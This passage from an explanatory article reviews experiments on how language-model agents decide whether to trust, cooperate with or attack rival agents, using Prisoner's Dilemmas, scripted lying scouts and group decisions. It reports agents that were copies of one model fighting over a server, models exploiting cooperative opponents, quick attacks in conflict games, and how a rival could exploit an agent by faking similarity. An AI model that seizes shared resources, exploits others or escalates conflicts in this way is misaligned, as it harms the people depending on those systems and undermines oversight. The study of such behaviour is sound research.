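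The models were much worse at judging whether to trust a score. Kundu and colleagues told them that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how an agent will behave. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that these scores were meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. In the earlier test, three of the nine models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

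A rival unwilling to coexist could easily take advantage of this. If it persuaded an agent that the two were 80 percent alike, most of the models tested would cooperate, and the rival would get a payoff of 3 instead of 1. Letting agents judge similarity for themselves would not prevent this. When models read another model's answers and reasoning, they generally rated it very similar to themselves, even on a hard exam where their answers had often differed.

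Even agents that really are similar can fight. The three agents that fought over the server were copies of one model, but they didn't know this at first and had different instructions. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their scores. An agent that expected its copies to defect when it did would have seen little to gain from defecting. Kundu and colleagues mention evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably, so later models may notice this more often.

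### When the other side really is hostile

A few experiments included an opponent that never changed its behavior. In one, Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and had it make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie, but it could identify the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent.

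More suspicion might not have helped the weaker models. In a second experiment, Anthropic divided the facts among four agents so that the shared evidence pointed to the wrong answer and each agent's private facts pointed to the right one. The agents needed to trust an honest dissenter. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would reduce errors from trusting too much but increase errors from trusting too little. Similarly, if developers make an agent warier of rivals that seem hostile, it will lose less to implacable ones but start more needless fights with fearful ones.

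Payne also describes an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which he and a colleague collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models. OpenAI's models made the opposite mistake from the agents on Anthropic's server. They kept cooperating even in hostile surroundings, where opponents took advantage of them, with catastrophic results for their scores. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors.

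A model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. OpenAI's models were the most trusting in that tournament, but GPT-5 was the quickest to attack in Chupilkin's game. Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent version of that game, but one Sonnet model won most of its nuclear crises when there was no deadline, and another fought its own copies over a server. These settings differed in model version, instructions, payoffs and time available. An agent therefore cannot safely assume that a rival built on a familiar model will be as peaceful or as aggressive as that model was elsewhere.

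A more direct test would pair agents with two kinds of rival that behave alike at first. One kind would reject or break every deal, and the other would attack only while it expected an attack. The agent could retaliate, make a small concession, offer a contract or destroy its rival. Researchers could count how often it destroyed a rival that would have made peace and how often it spared one that would never make peace. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game, which has benign and hostile players, would be a good starting point.
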